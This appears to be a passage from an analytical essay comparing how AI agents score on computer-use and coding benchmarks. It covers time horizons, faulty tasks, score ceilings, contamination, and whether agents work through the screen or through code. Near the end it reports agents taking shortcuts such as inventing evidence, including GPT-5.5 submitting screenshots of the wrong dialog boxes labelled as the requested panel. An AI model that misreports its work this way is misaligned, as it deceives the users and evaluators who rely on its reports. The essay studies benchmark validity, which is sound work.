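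### Testing the example on OSWorld 2.0

If a horizon describes an agent's general computer-use ability, it should be about the same on a benchmark with longer tasks. OSWorld 2.0's median task takes a skilled person 96 minutes, and Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of the benchmark's tasks in full. The rough method gives a horizon of 20 minutes from these figures, close to the 17 minutes from OSWorld-Verified, even though OSWorld 2.0's tasks are about 37 times as long.

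The two benchmarks also give an estimate of β for computer use. β is the fall in a model's log-odds from the shorter tasks to the longer ones, divided by the number of doublings in length. Opus 4.8's log-odds fall from 1.61 to −1.35 over 5.2 doublings, so β is 0.57. The table shows the same calculation for other models, using each model's highest score on *OSWorld 2.0*.

| Model | OSWorld-Verified | OSWorld 2.0 | Horizon from OSWorld-Verified | Horizon from OSWorld 2.0 | Estimated β |
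|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 83.4% | 20.6% | 17 minutes | 20 minutes | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82.8% | 18.2% | 16 minutes | 17 minutes | 0.59 |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.7% | 13.0% | 12 minutes | 11 minutes | 0.61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.1% | 8.3% | 8 minutes | 6 minutes | 0.64 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 73.1% | 4.6% | 8 minutes | 3 minutes | 0.77 |

For the three strongest models, the estimates are close to the 0.6 that METR measured on software, which is some support for having used the same value for OSWorld. The match is worse for Kimi K2.6, which has a higher OSWorld-Verified score than Sonnet 4.6 but completes only about half as many of the long tasks.

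METR suggested estimating β from two benchmarks in the same domain, but warned that they may differ in more than length. These two do, because OSWorld 2.0 also has messages that change the task partway through, windows that move, and many checkpoints that an agent must satisfy to complete a task. If these features make the tasks harder regardless of length, the calculation includes their effect in the effect of length and overestimates β. The close agreement between the horizons could then be partly a coincidence.

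### Success on shorter and longer tasks

Results broken down by length within one benchmark are a better test, because the tasks are otherwise more alike. For OSWorld 2.0, two annotators estimated how long each task would take a skilled person, and the researchers then divided the tasks into five groups. These are the shares that each model completed in full:

| Model | Under 45 min (25 tasks) | 45–90 min (21) | 90–137 min (24) | 137–163 min (21) | 163–360 min (17) |
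|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 24.0% | 19.0% | 16.7% | 4.8% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.0% | 19.0% | 16.7% | 5.0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.0% | 14.3% | 8.3% | 9.5% | 0% |
| MiniMax M3 | 8.0% | 9.5% | 4.2% | 0% | 0% |

Longer tasks are harder overall, but the success rate changes little up to about 137 minutes and then drops sharply. The horizon model predicts a steeper decline at the start. It predicts that GPT-5.5, with a horizon of 11 minutes, would complete about 32% of 25-minute tasks, but GPT-5.5 completed 24% of the shortest group. No AI model reached 50% in any group, so the horizons calculated from OSWorld 2.0 are extrapolations to tasks shorter than most of those in the benchmark.

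The zeros in the last column may reflect the small number of tasks. The model predicts that GPT-5.5 would complete about 6% of four-hour tasks, and at that rate an agent attempting 17 of them would complete none about a third of the time. The other groups are small too. GPT-5.5's 24% is six tasks out of 25, and two fewer successes would have put it at 16%.

The researchers conclude that the time-horizon trends METR found in software carry over only partly to computer use. They grouped tasks as easy, medium or hard for people by estimated completion time, and for agents by the average partial score of five models. Of the tasks that take people over two hours, 76.3% were also hard for agents. But of the tasks that take people less than 30 minutes, only 11.1% were easy for agents and 44.4% were hard. Timing explains part of this difference. A person can easily close a pop-up that moves around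 the screen, but an agent that works from occasional screenshots clicks where the pop-up used to be.

That explanation is plausible, but the percentages for short tasks seem to be based on very few tasks. If the three groups cover all 108 tasks, the published figures fit only a split of 9, 61 and 38. The 11.1% would then be one of the nine short tasks, and the 44.4% would be four of them. The thresholds for what counts as easy or hard for an agent are also illustrative, as the paper acknowledges.

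On SWE-bench Verified, the latest models have almost the opposite problem, because they solve nearly everything. Vals AI publishes their success rates for each band of estimated time:

| Model | Under 15 min | 15 min–1 hour | 1–4 hours | Over 4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 98% | 97% | 90% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97% | 95% | 98% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 97% | 95% | 100% | 100% |

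Claude Opus 5 does worse on tasks of one to four hours than on the shortest ones, and its first three figures are close to what a β of 0.6 and a horizon of about 25 hours would predict. GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro do slightly better on the one-to-four-hour tasks, so the horizon model does not fit their results. But the whole difference comes from a few of the 42 tasks in that band. Claude solved about 38, GPT-5.6 Sol 41 and DeepSeek all 42.

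METR saw a similar pattern on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Weaker models did worse on questions that took people longer, but this relation faded as scores approached the maximum. METR excluded benchmarks from its main analysis if β was below 0.25 for more than half of the models, because a horizon means little when length hardly affects success. SWE-bench Verified may now fail that test for the newest models. Fable 5's 10-hour coding horizon in the worked example and the ratio of 31 that depends on it therefore deserve little weight.

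Without results broken down by task length, it is harder to tell whether the same thing is happening on OSWorld-Verified. METR included task-level data for OSWorld in the first item on its list of useful future experiments.

### Estimating difficulty from models' scores

Another way to correct for difficulty is to infer it from many models' scores instead of from human times, much as examiners can infer that a question was hard because even strong candidates got it wrong. This technique is called item response theory, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) applies it to whole benchmarks. Each model gets an ability value and each benchmark a difficulty value, fitted to reproduce all the known scores as closely as possible. Models tested on several benchmarks link those benchmarks, so even models with no benchmark in common can be placed on the same scale.

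The scores collected earlier show how this differs from using human times. If log-odds on both benchmarks rise equally with ability, a model's coding log-odds minus its computer-use log-odds estimates how much harder OSWorld is. The difference is 0.77 for Opus 4.5, 0.44 for Opus 4.8 and 1.21 for Fable 5, and it is positive for every model with scores on both benchmarks. By this method, OSWorld is the harder benchmark, even though its tasks take people about an eighth as long as the coding tasks.

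The two corrections disagree because they define difficulty differently. If difficulty is measured by how long tasks take people, a low score on short tasks counts as a weakness in the agent, but if it is inferred from models' scores, the same low score counts as evidence that the tasks are hard. A statistical estimate that assigns each model a single ability can't show that models are worse at computer use than at coding, because it treats any such weakness as part of OSWorld's difficulty.

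The difference in log-odds between the two benchmarks is better suited to comparing rates of progress. If OSWorld's difficulty relative to SWE-bench Verified stays fixed, this difference should stay about the same from one generation of models to the next. A steady fall would mean that computer use was catching up, and a steady rise would mean that it was falling behind. Anthropic's models show no steady trend. The difference was 1.23 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024, using its higher score on the original OSWorld, and almost the same for Fable 5 in June 2026, but much smaller for the Opus models in between. A full analysis would use many more models and estimate how strongly scores on each benchmark depend on ability. It would still need reliable scores near the top of SWE-bench Verified, where a few faulty tasks can change a model's log-odds more than a real improvement does.

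## Human baselines, faulty tasks and saturation

Both benchmarks contain tasks that an agent can fail even after doing the work correctly, so the highest score a capable agent can expect is probably below 100%. Where that limit lies matters more as scores rise. If the limit on OSWorld-Verified is 93%, for example, an agent scoring 86% can gain only 7 more points, so later improvements will hardly show. Human performance is a poor guide to the limit because only OSWorld has a measured human success rate, and models have already passed it.

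### The students behind OSWorld's 72%

Xie and colleagues reported a human baseline of 72.36% from computer-science students who were new to the software. The published success rates for each application match whole numbers of tasks that add up to 267 out of 369, so the baseline seems to be based on one graded attempt per task. If so, its standard error is about 2.3 percentage points.

The students did about equally well in the paper's five broad categories of task (70.5% to 75.0%), but individual applications varied far more. They completed 38 of the 47 presentation tasks, 29 of the 47 spreadsheet tasks and only 7 of the 15 tasks in Thunderbird, an email program. Their success also fell sharply on the tasks that took longest:

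| Time people needed | Tasks | Completed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 minute | 106 | 90 | 84.91% |
| 1 to 3 minutes | 148 | 120 | 81.08% |
| Over 3 minutes | 115 | 57 | 49.57% |

The task counts here are reconstructed from the published percentages. The paper puts 30.17% of the tasks in the slowest group, which leaves 1% of the benchmark unaccounted for, but a count of 115 tasks (31.17%) fits all the other figures.

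The slowest group of tasks accounted for 58 of the 102 failures. Those tasks may have been harder, but unfamiliarity with the software could also explain much of the pattern. The times seem to come from the same students, and someone lost in an unfamiliar program is likely to be slow and to fail.

Xie and colleagues didn't analyse why people failed, and remarked only that people often make careless errors, when discussing repetitive jobs such as copying and pasting in spreadsheets. Epoch AI assumes that the causes were a mix of ambiguous instructions, low motivation and invalid tasks. The mix affects the highest score an agent can reach, because an agent can avoid carelessness but can't complete an invalid task. Nobody has published a breakdown of the 102 failures.

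### What "above human level" means on OSWorld-Verified

XLANG Lab reported no new human test when it revised the benchmark. In its announcement, the lab divided CoACT-1's 60.76% on the revised tasks by the original human score of about 72% and concluded that the best system had reached 84.4% of human capability. The two scores come from different versions of the benchmark, and the students might well have scored higher on the revised one, since the new graders accept some correct answers that the old ones rejected.

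The number of tasks also differs, but this has little effect. Without the eight Google Drive tasks, the students' score would be between 71.7% and 74.0%.

An agent that scores above 72% on OSWorld-Verified has completed a larger share of tasks than students new to the software did on an older version with stricter graders. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 72.7% in February 2026, which was within sampling error of the students' score. The best single models now reach 86%, which is clearly above it. Neither result shows that agents are better than someone who works in spreadsheets every day, who would probably do much better than the students on the slow tasks.

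A higher total score also doesn't mean an agent can do everything the students could. In Xie and colleagues' first experiments, agents could force-quit a frozen program from the command line, which people found hard, but failed to remove the highlighting from a document.

### No human success rate for coding

SWE-bench Verified has estimates of how long its tasks take, but nobody seems to have given engineers the same bug reports and run the hidden tests on their patches. The maintainers' fixes all pass, but other engineers might not score 100%, since the tests can reject valid fixes that differ from the maintainers'.

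No measurement therefore supports claims that coding agents have passed human level or are a certain number of points away from it. It is also impossible to say whether coding or computer use reached human level first, because only computer use has a date for reaching it.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compares agents with a human standard in a different way, by having four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest review patches that had passed the automated grader. The maintainers would have declined to merge many of them. The study covers only 3 of the 12 repositories and 95 of the 500 tasks. Acceptance also requires more than fixing the bug, since a maintainer can reject a working patch for being hard to maintain. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that an agent scoring 95% has done 95% of the work.

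### Faults in OSWorld's tasks

Epoch AI estimates that about 10% of OSWorld's tasks have serious errors. One reviewer inspected every task and a second checked a random sample, and the published percentages are based on how often the two agreed. They reviewed the revised tasks, and later edits may have fixed some of the errors they found.

Some of the errors cause correct work to fail. In one task, the agent must calculate a price from a spreadsheet. The reference answer is 24.93, but Epoch AI calculated 25.27. In another, the agent must find cars available at Boston's airport from the 10th to the 11th of next month, but the grader also requires noon as the time on both days, which is not in the instruction. A third task refers to an "IMDB Top 30 list" that the reviewers could not identify.

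Other errors let bad work pass. In one task, a user complains that a spreadsheet's cells are too big and asks the agent to zoom out a little. The grader checks only that the zoom level is below 260%, so an agent that shrinks the sheet to an unreadable 10% gets full credit.

About 10% of the tasks also depend on live websites. The grader for a hotel search on TripAdvisor checks for elements at exact positions in the page's code, so a redesign of the site could make the task impossible. Changes to these websites can lower or raise scores even when the agents stay the same.

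Ambiguous instructions are harder to count. One task asks the agent to align the first text box on three slides, which could mean moving the box or aligning the text inside it. On two of the slides, the box also belongs to a group, and it's unclear whether the instruction applies to the whole group. One reviewer considered the instruction too ambiguous to follow, while the other guessed the intended meaning. Epoch AI argues that ambiguity affects at most 28% of tasks, because people completed the other 72%. That limit seems too low to me, because people may have completed some ambiguous tasks by guessing correctly, as the second reviewer did.

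Serious errors in 10% of the tasks don't necessarily limit scores to 90%, because graders that are too lax don't lower scores and an agent can sometimes guess what a faulty task is meant to require.

### Wrong verdicts in 150 failed runs

A more direct way to estimate the ceiling is to check whether the agent really failed in runs scored as failures. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, did this for 150 public runs from five benchmarks. Fifty-seven runs came from OSWorld-Verified and covered three agents, and the rest came from four sets of web tasks.

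Two AI models, GPT-5.5 and a version of Claude Sonnet, independently judged every run using its screenshots, actions and reasoning. Two groups of people then judged 104 of the runs without seeing the models' answers, including all 74 on which the models had disagreed about the verdict or the cause of failure. A majority vote settled the remaining disagreements, and the models' shared verdict stood for the other 46 runs.

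Of the 150 runs marked as failures, 23 (15.3%, 95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%) were marked wrongly. In 16 of these, the grader rejected work that met the instruction, and in the other 7 the task was broken. On OSWorld, 10 of the 57 failure verdicts (17.5%) were wrong, 8 because of the grader. One OSWorld task asked for the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery data.

The OSWorld figure is imprecise. The same method gives an interval of about 10% to 29%, and a single faulty task can count more than once if several agents failed it. The judges also disagreed on the 104 runs they all reviewed, where the share of verdicts they considered wrong ranged from 7.7% for Claude to 20.2% for one human group. Dong and colleagues sampled only failures, so they can't say how often a grader passes bad work.

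The 17.5% is a share of failures, not of all tasks. For an agent that fails 40% of tasks, it amounts to 7% of the benchmark, which would put the ceiling at 93%. If the same 7% stayed faulty, those tasks would account for half the failures of an agent scoring 86%. If graders had wrongly marked 17.5% of the students' 102 failures, 18 of them would have been successes, and the human score would be about 77%.

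The audit also classified 122 real failures across the five benchmarks by cause. The most common cause, in 36 cases, was repeating an action that had no effect. Clicking the wrong place or control caused only 9. Inaccurate clicks had been far more common in Xie and colleagues' sample from 2024. Dong and colleagues counted only the earliest decisive mistake in each run, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but inaccurate clicking no longer looks like the main obstacle.

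### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI examined 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks, 27.6% of the set, that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. OpenAI concluded that at least 59.4% of these tasks had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible to solve, even for a capable person.

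In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow and accepted only one particular implementation. For example, the tests for one task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, import a function called `get_annotation`. That name isn't in the bug report, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In a further 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for things that weren't in the report. One SymPy task describes a single bug in a function, but its tests come from a change that fixed three. A further 5.1% of the tasks had other faults.

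The 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently. It corresponds to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the full 500. The other 362 tasks may also have faults, but these can't have been serious obstacles, since o3 solved those tasks consistently.

In the audit, OpenAI also checked for contamination, meaning a model's exposure in training to a benchmark's tasks or answers. It had GPT-5 question three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, for up to 15 turns per task to see whether they could recall details they should not have known. All three reproduced parts of the original fix or the exact wording of the report for some tasks. Gemini gave the corrected line of code when given only a task's ID number.

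GPT-5 had access to the answers while it questioned the models, so its questions could have revealed some of them. OpenAI used a second model to check the strongest examples for such leaks and also reviewed them by hand. The larger weakness is that OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks each model had memorized, or how many points this added to its score.

### How a ceiling flattens progress

If 82 tasks were impossible, no agent could score above 83.6%. The calculation below is for a hypothetical agent that improves by the same amount at each step, with its log-odds of success on the sound tasks rising by 1.

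| Step | Score on sound tasks | Score on all tasks | Apparent gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50.0% | 41.8% | |
| 1 | 73.1% | 61.1% | 0.78 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 73.6% | 0.57 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 79.6% | 0.34 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 82.1% | 0.16 |

Log-odds are calculated with a ceiling of 100%, so steady progress appears to slow as scores approach a real ceiling that is lower. Actual scores in late 2025 showed a similar slowdown. OpenAI notes that the best result rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and asks whether the models or the tasks were responsible.

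Repairing impossible tasks raises scores. Suppose 10% of a benchmark's tasks are impossible and an agent solves 80% of the rest, for a score of 72%. If the benchmark team repairs the impossible tasks, and the repaired tasks are as hard as the others, the same agent scores 80%.

A weaker agent gains less. One that solves 35% of the sound tasks would see its score rise from 31.5% to 35%. This weakens the earlier evidence that the revision had not made OSWorld much easier, because the best of the three models in that comparison scored only about 32% before the revision. Differences in scaffolds could easily have hidden a gain of three or four points, while the same repairs could raise a current model's score by twice as much.

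### Scores above the apparent ceiling

Coding agents have scored above 83.6%, the share of tasks that OpenAI did not consider faulty. Vals AI lists Claude Opus 5 with mini-SWE-agent at 97.0%, or 485 of the 500 tasks. Even if it solved all of the other 418 tasks, it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 that OpenAI considered faulty.

OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that reviewers had judged almost impossible, and memory is one explanation. One of the tasks, from the web framework Django, requires a parameter called `edit_only` that the bug report doesn't call for. GPT-5.2's reasoning includes the fact that Django added this parameter around version 4.1. The model could have learned this from the release notes without seeing the task.

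But memory may not explain all of it. The reviewers' category includes tasks that are extremely difficult rather than impossible, and o3 may have solved some of them in a few of its 64 runs. A stronger model might guess a likely function name from the style of the surrounding code. It might also notice the two bugs next to the reported one and fix all three, which would satisfy tests that are too wide. The scores are consistent with any of these explanations, though a model that guesses well has shown some skill.

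The two kinds of fault can partly cancel out. GPT-5.2 solved 400 tasks, a score of 80.0%. If 31 of those were among the 82 faulty tasks, it solved 369 of the 418 sound ones, or 88%. Its published score would then be lower than its success rate on sound tasks, even though the score includes passes that may have depended on memory.

OSWorld's figures are easier to reconcile. The best single models score 86% and the best framework scores 90.2%, both below the 93% ceiling. Epoch AI's finding that 10% of tasks contain serious errors is also compatible with these scores, because some of those errors help agents and the maintainers have continued to edit the tasks.

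Brand and Denain called SWE-bench Verified's error rate "relatively low" in their 2025 review, but Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed". Part of the reason may be that faulty tasks can explain a larger share of failures as scores rise. At a score of 60%, the 82 faulty tasks could explain at most about two-fifths of the failures, but at 80.9% they could explain most of them. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement but later estimated, in *Separating signal from noise*, that about 30% of its tasks are broken.

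SWE-bench Verified is now saturated, meaning its top scores are too close to the ceiling to separate models. The first and third models on Vals AI's list score 97.0% and 96.2%, a difference of four tasks. Vals AI no longer runs the benchmark on new models. OSWorld-Verified is not quite saturated, but several of the best single models score within about one percentage point of one another.

### What the ceilings do to the comparison of rates

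As noted earlier, the period from Opus 4.5 to Fable 5 was one of the few in which coding gained more log-odds than computer use. That result assumes a ceiling of 100% on both benchmarks. Dividing each score by a different assumed ceiling before taking log-odds gives different results. The 93% ceiling used below comes from the audit of failed runs, and the 98% ceiling for coding is a guess that leaves room for Opus 5's score.

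| Assumed ceilings | Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.8: coding | Computer use | Opus 4.5 to Fable 5: coding | Computer use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding 100%, computer use 100% | 0.61 | 0.94 | 1.50 | 1.06 |
| Coding 100%, computer use 93% | 0.61 | 1.25 | 1.50 | 1.45 |
| Coding 98%, computer use 93% | 0.69 | 1.25 | 1.90 | 1.45 |

Coding's lead in the period to Fable 5 almost disappears if the ceiling for computer use is 93%, but it returns if the coding ceiling is also lowered by two points. The audits aren't precise enough to establish which of these rows is right, so the Fable 5 comparison can't show which skill was improving faster. Computer use leads in every row of the comparison that ends with Opus 4.8, although part of that lead is due to Anthropic's change of scaffold.

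### Which way each fault pushes

In the early period, faulty tasks made computer use look worse relative to coding. OpenAI had screened the coding tasks before the first SWE-bench Verified score came out, while OSWorld kept its original faults until July 2025. The effect was probably modest. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 22.0% on the original OSWorld, 27 points below its coding score. Even if a fifth of the OSWorld tasks had been impossible, it would have solved only 27.5% of the rest, leaving a gap of more than 21 points.

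The repairs then made computer use appear to improve faster than it did. The faulty coding tests also made computer use look closer to coding than it was, because they held down coding scores as those approached 80% in late 2025. Without the faulty tests, coding would probably have passed 80% sooner, and computer use would have reached that score more than five months after coding.

Contamination inflates coding scores more than computer-use scores, and the gap is probably larger in recent results. Fable 5's score of 95.0% means that it passed at least 57 of the 82 faulty tasks. If Opus 4.5 passed about 31 of them, as GPT-5.2 did, faulty tasks account for at least 26 of Fable 5's net gain of roughly 70 tasks over Opus 4.5. Some of those passes may reflect memorisation rather than better programming.

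OSWorld's tasks and reference files are also public. Epoch AI rates its contamination risk as medium and knew of no agent that had downloaded the answers during a test, but nobody seems to have checked whether models have memorised OSWorld tasks, as OpenAI did for SWE-bench Verified. If they have, contamination inflates coding scores relative to computer-use scores by less than it appears to. The effect of lax grading on the comparison is just as uncertain, because there is no review like METR's for desktop tasks.

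The faults that remain in OSWorld-Verified now make computer use look further behind software engineering than it is. If the highest achievable scores are 98% for software engineering and 93% for computer use, the gap between the two shrinks from 10 points to between 5 and 6 for Fable 5, and from about 5 points to less than 1 for Opus 4.8.

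## Checking whether computer-use scores measure use of the screen

An agent can pass OSWorld tasks by writing programs instead of operating the GUI. The comparison so far has treated OSWorld as a test of GUI use, but if agents increasingly write programs to pass it, part of the rise in computer-use scores reflects coding.

### How much of OSWorld code can solve

Epoch AI classified every OSWorld task by how much it depends on the screen. An agent can complete about 15% of the tasks using only a terminal. One of these is to install a VS Code extension from a file, which takes a single command. In another 30%, scripts can replace much of the intended screen work. In one such task, the agent must fill each blank cell in part of a spreadsheet with the value above it. The agent has to find out which spreadsheet is open, but a short Python script can do the rest.

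Agents sometimes work this way. Epoch AI saw Claude Sonnet 4 install openpyxl and pandas, two Python libraries for spreadsheets and tables, during a task that involved copying contact details from several documents into an Excel table. The model's scaffold didn't include a tool for running code. Epoch AI didn't count how often this happens.

These shares limit how much of the rise coding could explain. The best single-model score went from 12.24% in April 2024 to about 86% in August 2026, a gain of 74 points across the two versions of OSWorld. If agents went from solving none of the tasks in Epoch AI's two groups to solving all of them, their score would rise by only 45 points. The other 29 points would have to come from tasks that depend more on using the screen.

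That calculation depends on the remaining tasks needing the screen, and later experiments suggest that many of them don't. *Towards Universal Digital Agents* reports that when coding agents attempted OSWorld-Verified from the command line, Codex with GPT-5.5 scored 54.0% and Claude Code with Opus 4.7 scored 49.9%. An audit raised these scores to 71.8% and 68.5%. The same models had scored 78.7% and 78.0% through the screen, but those scores did not receive the same audit, so the audited figures probably understate the gap between the command line and the screen.

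In *WeaveBench*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) avoided that problem by judging both kinds of run the same way. They gave GPT-5.5 the OSWorld tasks twice, once with screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard, and once with only a command line and code, including a way to control the browser by program. A second copy of GPT-5.5 then inspected the machine and decided whether the agent had done what the user wanted, regardless of method. The command-line agent, which never saw the screen, passed 79.1% of tasks and the screen agent passed 77.3%, a difference well within sampling error. The command-line agent took 14.3 steps on average, about half the screen agent's 29.0.

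GPT-5.5's command-line score was 54.0%, 71.8% or 79.1%, depending on the scaffold and the judging. Part of the difference comes from OSWorld's own graders, which sometimes check for a state that a person using the application would leave behind. A program can produce the requested result without leaving that state. OSWorld's official scoring therefore favors use of the screen to some extent, even though the benchmark doesn't require it.

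Phone benchmarks have the same problem. Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the GUI Paradigm*, looked for command-line solutions to the 116 tasks in AndroidWorld, a benchmark of everyday phone tasks, and found them for 103. The other 13 involved things like reading a receipt in a photo, drawing freehand or recording audio.

### How agents divide their work between code and the screen

Even when a program could solve a task, an agent may solve it another way. *OSWorld 2.0* analyzes what agents used their actions for. GPT-5.5 used 78% of its actions for code, files or calls to an application's API, an interface designed for other programs. Opus 4.7 used about 37% of its actions for these methods and about 37% for the screen.

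The researchers ran each model only once and describe these figures as patterns rather than evidence that one style works better. They noticed that GPT-5.5 did well on tasks with structured data and less well when an important condition appeared only on the screen. Two models with similar computer-use scores may therefore have reached them with different skills.

Counting only calls to screen-control tools can understate how much a model uses the screen. In Li and colleagues' own benchmark, only 33.9% of GPT-5.5's tool calls went to those tools, but the model also took screenshots and moved the mouse by typing shell commands. Including those commands raises the share of calls that used the screen to 62.9%.

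How much an agent uses the screen or the command line also depends on the task. *HybridCUA* (2026) describes an agent trained to use both. On OSWorld, it used the command line for 84% of its steps in operating-system tasks and the screen for 74% of its steps in Chrome. It mostly used commands to edit content and the screen to adjust positions and layout. In the statistics tasks of *OSWorld-Science* (2026), a benchmark of scientific software, agents used only a command shell in 183 of 240 runs. Statisticians often work in code too, so using the shell doesn't necessarily avoid the task, but these runs are little evidence of whether the agents can use a statistics program's menus.

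Access to a command line can also change the score. *CUA-Universe* (2026) compares one trained agent with and without it on the same 244 OSWorld tasks, excluding those about the operating system or several applications. With the command line, the agent solved a net 41 more tasks, a gain of about 17 points, which is larger than the current gap of 5 to 10 points between OSWorld-Verified and SWE-bench Verified. Some of the gain may come from an extra sentence in the prompt giving the input file's location. The effect also varies between agents, since code-enabled entries on the official OSWorld-Verified list don't always score higher.

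### The same tasks through the screen and through commands

Most comparisons of coding with computer use change the tasks, the graders and the interface at once. *GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) changed only the interface, comparing agents that used a graphical user interface (GUI) with agents that used a command-line interface (CLI). The 440 tasks covered 18 desktop applications, including spreadsheets, audio editors and a 3D design program. Each task had the same goal, starting state and grader for both kinds of agent.

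The researchers began with tasks from an existing benchmark, whose instructions often specified which menus to use. They rewrote each instruction to describe only the desired result. They also removed tasks that made sense in only one interface and checked the rest by hand.

The screen agents saw screenshots and could click, drag, scroll and type. Their instructions forbade opening a terminal or running scripts, even through the GUI. The command-line agents could read files, but to change anything they had to use "skills", which in this experiment are sets of ready-made commands for an application, with documentation. The skill for the diagram editor draw.io, for instance, has commands for adding a page, a labelled shape or a connecting line. The skills came from *CLI-Anything* (Yang, Fan and Huang, 2026).

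The ban on direct editing matters because an agent that can write any program might produce the right file without ever using the application. Zhou and colleagues wanted to compare two ways of operating an application, so their command-line agents were not free to code as they liked. The table shows the share of tasks on which each model passed every check:

| Model | Screen | Commands, original skills | Commands, added skills |
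|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 24.3% | Not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.9% | 24.3% | Not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.1% | 25.2% | Not tested |
| GPT-5.5 | Not tested | 48.2% | 69.3% |

With the original skills, the best screen agent beat the best command-line agent by 11 points. The advantage was much larger for the three models that worked in both interfaces, which each scored between 24 and 35 points higher through the screen.

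The main reason was that the skills were incomplete. In a sample of 80 failed command-line runs, the researchers attributed 93.8% to missing or faulty skills. One task was to add four chapter labels to an audio project. The screen agents added them through the application's menus, but the skill provided no reliable way to create labels the grader could find. Overall, the original skills could satisfy only 37.6% of the graders' individual checks.

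Zhou and colleagues then had GPT-5.5 repair the skills until they could satisfy every check. GPT-5.5's score as an agent rose from 48.2% to 69.3%, although the model had not changed. The score for tasks in note-taking and reference software rose most, from 22.4% to 81.6%. The score for web tasks stayed at 35.3%, and the score for spreadsheets fell slightly.

The 69.3% is an upper bound for this method rather than a score an ordinary user could expect, because the repairs used information from the graders. In effect, GPT-5.5 had access to what the test would check when it built the tools. The best screen score, 59.1%, also came from a different model, GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 scored twice as high as GPT-5.4 with the original skills and might well have beaten 59.1% through the screen too, so some of the 10-point lead for commands could come from using a newer model.

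Using the same grader doesn't make the test entirely neutral either. One task asked for a sphere labelled "Planet" in the design program FreeCAD. Someone adding a sphere through the menus gets an object with the internal name "Sphere" and then changes its label. The command-line agent made a similar object but used "Planet" as its internal name. Every check on the sphere failed because the grader looked for the name that the GUI would have assigned. In cases like this, an agent that uses the screen has an advantage, even though both agents receive the same instruction.

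Screen agents failed for different reasons. Of 80 failed runs, the researchers attributed 61.3% to carrying out a sequence of operations incorrectly and the rest to not finding the right control. On a task to draw a four-page diagram, screen agents ran out of steps with much of it missing, while command-line agents created the pages and shapes directly. Telling screen agents which menus to use hardly raised their scores, because they still had to carry out the procedure without a mistake. On 176 tasks, detailed instructions raised GPT-5.4's score from 59.7% to 60.2%, or one extra task, though the model finished about 20% faster.

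The experiment gives some support to the idea that using the screen holds agents back. With a complete set of commands, GPT-5.5 passed more tasks than any screen agent and took an average of 163 seconds, compared with 456 for GPT-5.4 through the screen. But the same models did far worse through commands when the skills were incomplete, so an apparent gap between the two interfaces can depend as much on the available tools as on the model. A high score with skills also doesn't measure coding in the way SWE-bench does, because calling ready-made commands is different from repairing software.

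*OpenComputer* (2026), the benchmark from which Zhou and colleagues took their tasks, includes a test of whether agents do better when they are free to write code. Claude Sonnet 4.6 could use skills, shell commands and Python on 343 tasks, but it passed fewer than screen agents did. The same model scored 73.0% through the screen. The original instructions were written with the GUI in mind, which may have helped the screen agents.

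### Tasks that need both interfaces

Li and colleagues designed WeaveBench to test whether agents can combine the two interfaces. Its 114 tasks should be impossible with either one alone. In one, the agent has to notice a rise in server errors on a dashboard, correct the web server's configuration file and return to the dashboard to check the result.

The best combination of model and scaffold, Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, passed 41.2% of the tasks. With the OpenClaw scaffold, Opus 4.7 passed 35.1% using both interfaces, 3.5% using only commands and 1.8% using only the screen. The low scores with a single interface confirm that the tasks need both, but they don't show which skill is weaker, because the researchers selected tasks that need both. The screen-only runs also failed partly because the screenshots filled up the model's input before it finished the task.

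Li and colleagues argue that the screen is the main constraint, and write that models did worst in the two areas that rely most on it, three-dimensional work and design. Their published scores don't support this. Design was GPT-5.5's best area, at 40.0%, and Opus 4.7 did worst in data analysis.

Misreading the screen accounted for less than 4% of 1,735 failed runs by three leading models, so better perception alone would fix few of the failures. The largest category, at 35.2%, was taking shortcuts such as inventing evidence. Another 30.4% came from problems with long tasks, such as stopping too early.

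Some of the shortcuts show why a final file is poor evidence that an agent used the screen. One task asked the agent to rearrange a document using a panel in LibreOffice Writer and to provide screenshots of the panel. GPT-5.5 edited the document's underlying code instead and submitted pictures of other dialog boxes, labelled as the panel. The judge examined the agent's actions as well as the results and gave it no credit. When Li and colleagues had a judge look only at the results, GPT-5.5's pass rate rose from 33.3% to 53.5%. Changing a file with code usually isn't cheating on OSWorld, but OSWorld scores also don't show whether an agent used code or the screen.

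### What matched tasks say about the cause of the gap

If the screen caused the gap between coding and computer-use scores, the same model should do clearly better on the same desktop tasks when it can work in code. The evidence from 2026 mostly doesn't show this. GPT-5.5 did about equally well on OSWorld through the screen and through code when the same judge assessed both sets of results. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, models did better through the screen with the original skills, and did better with commands only after the skills were repaired with guidance from the graders.

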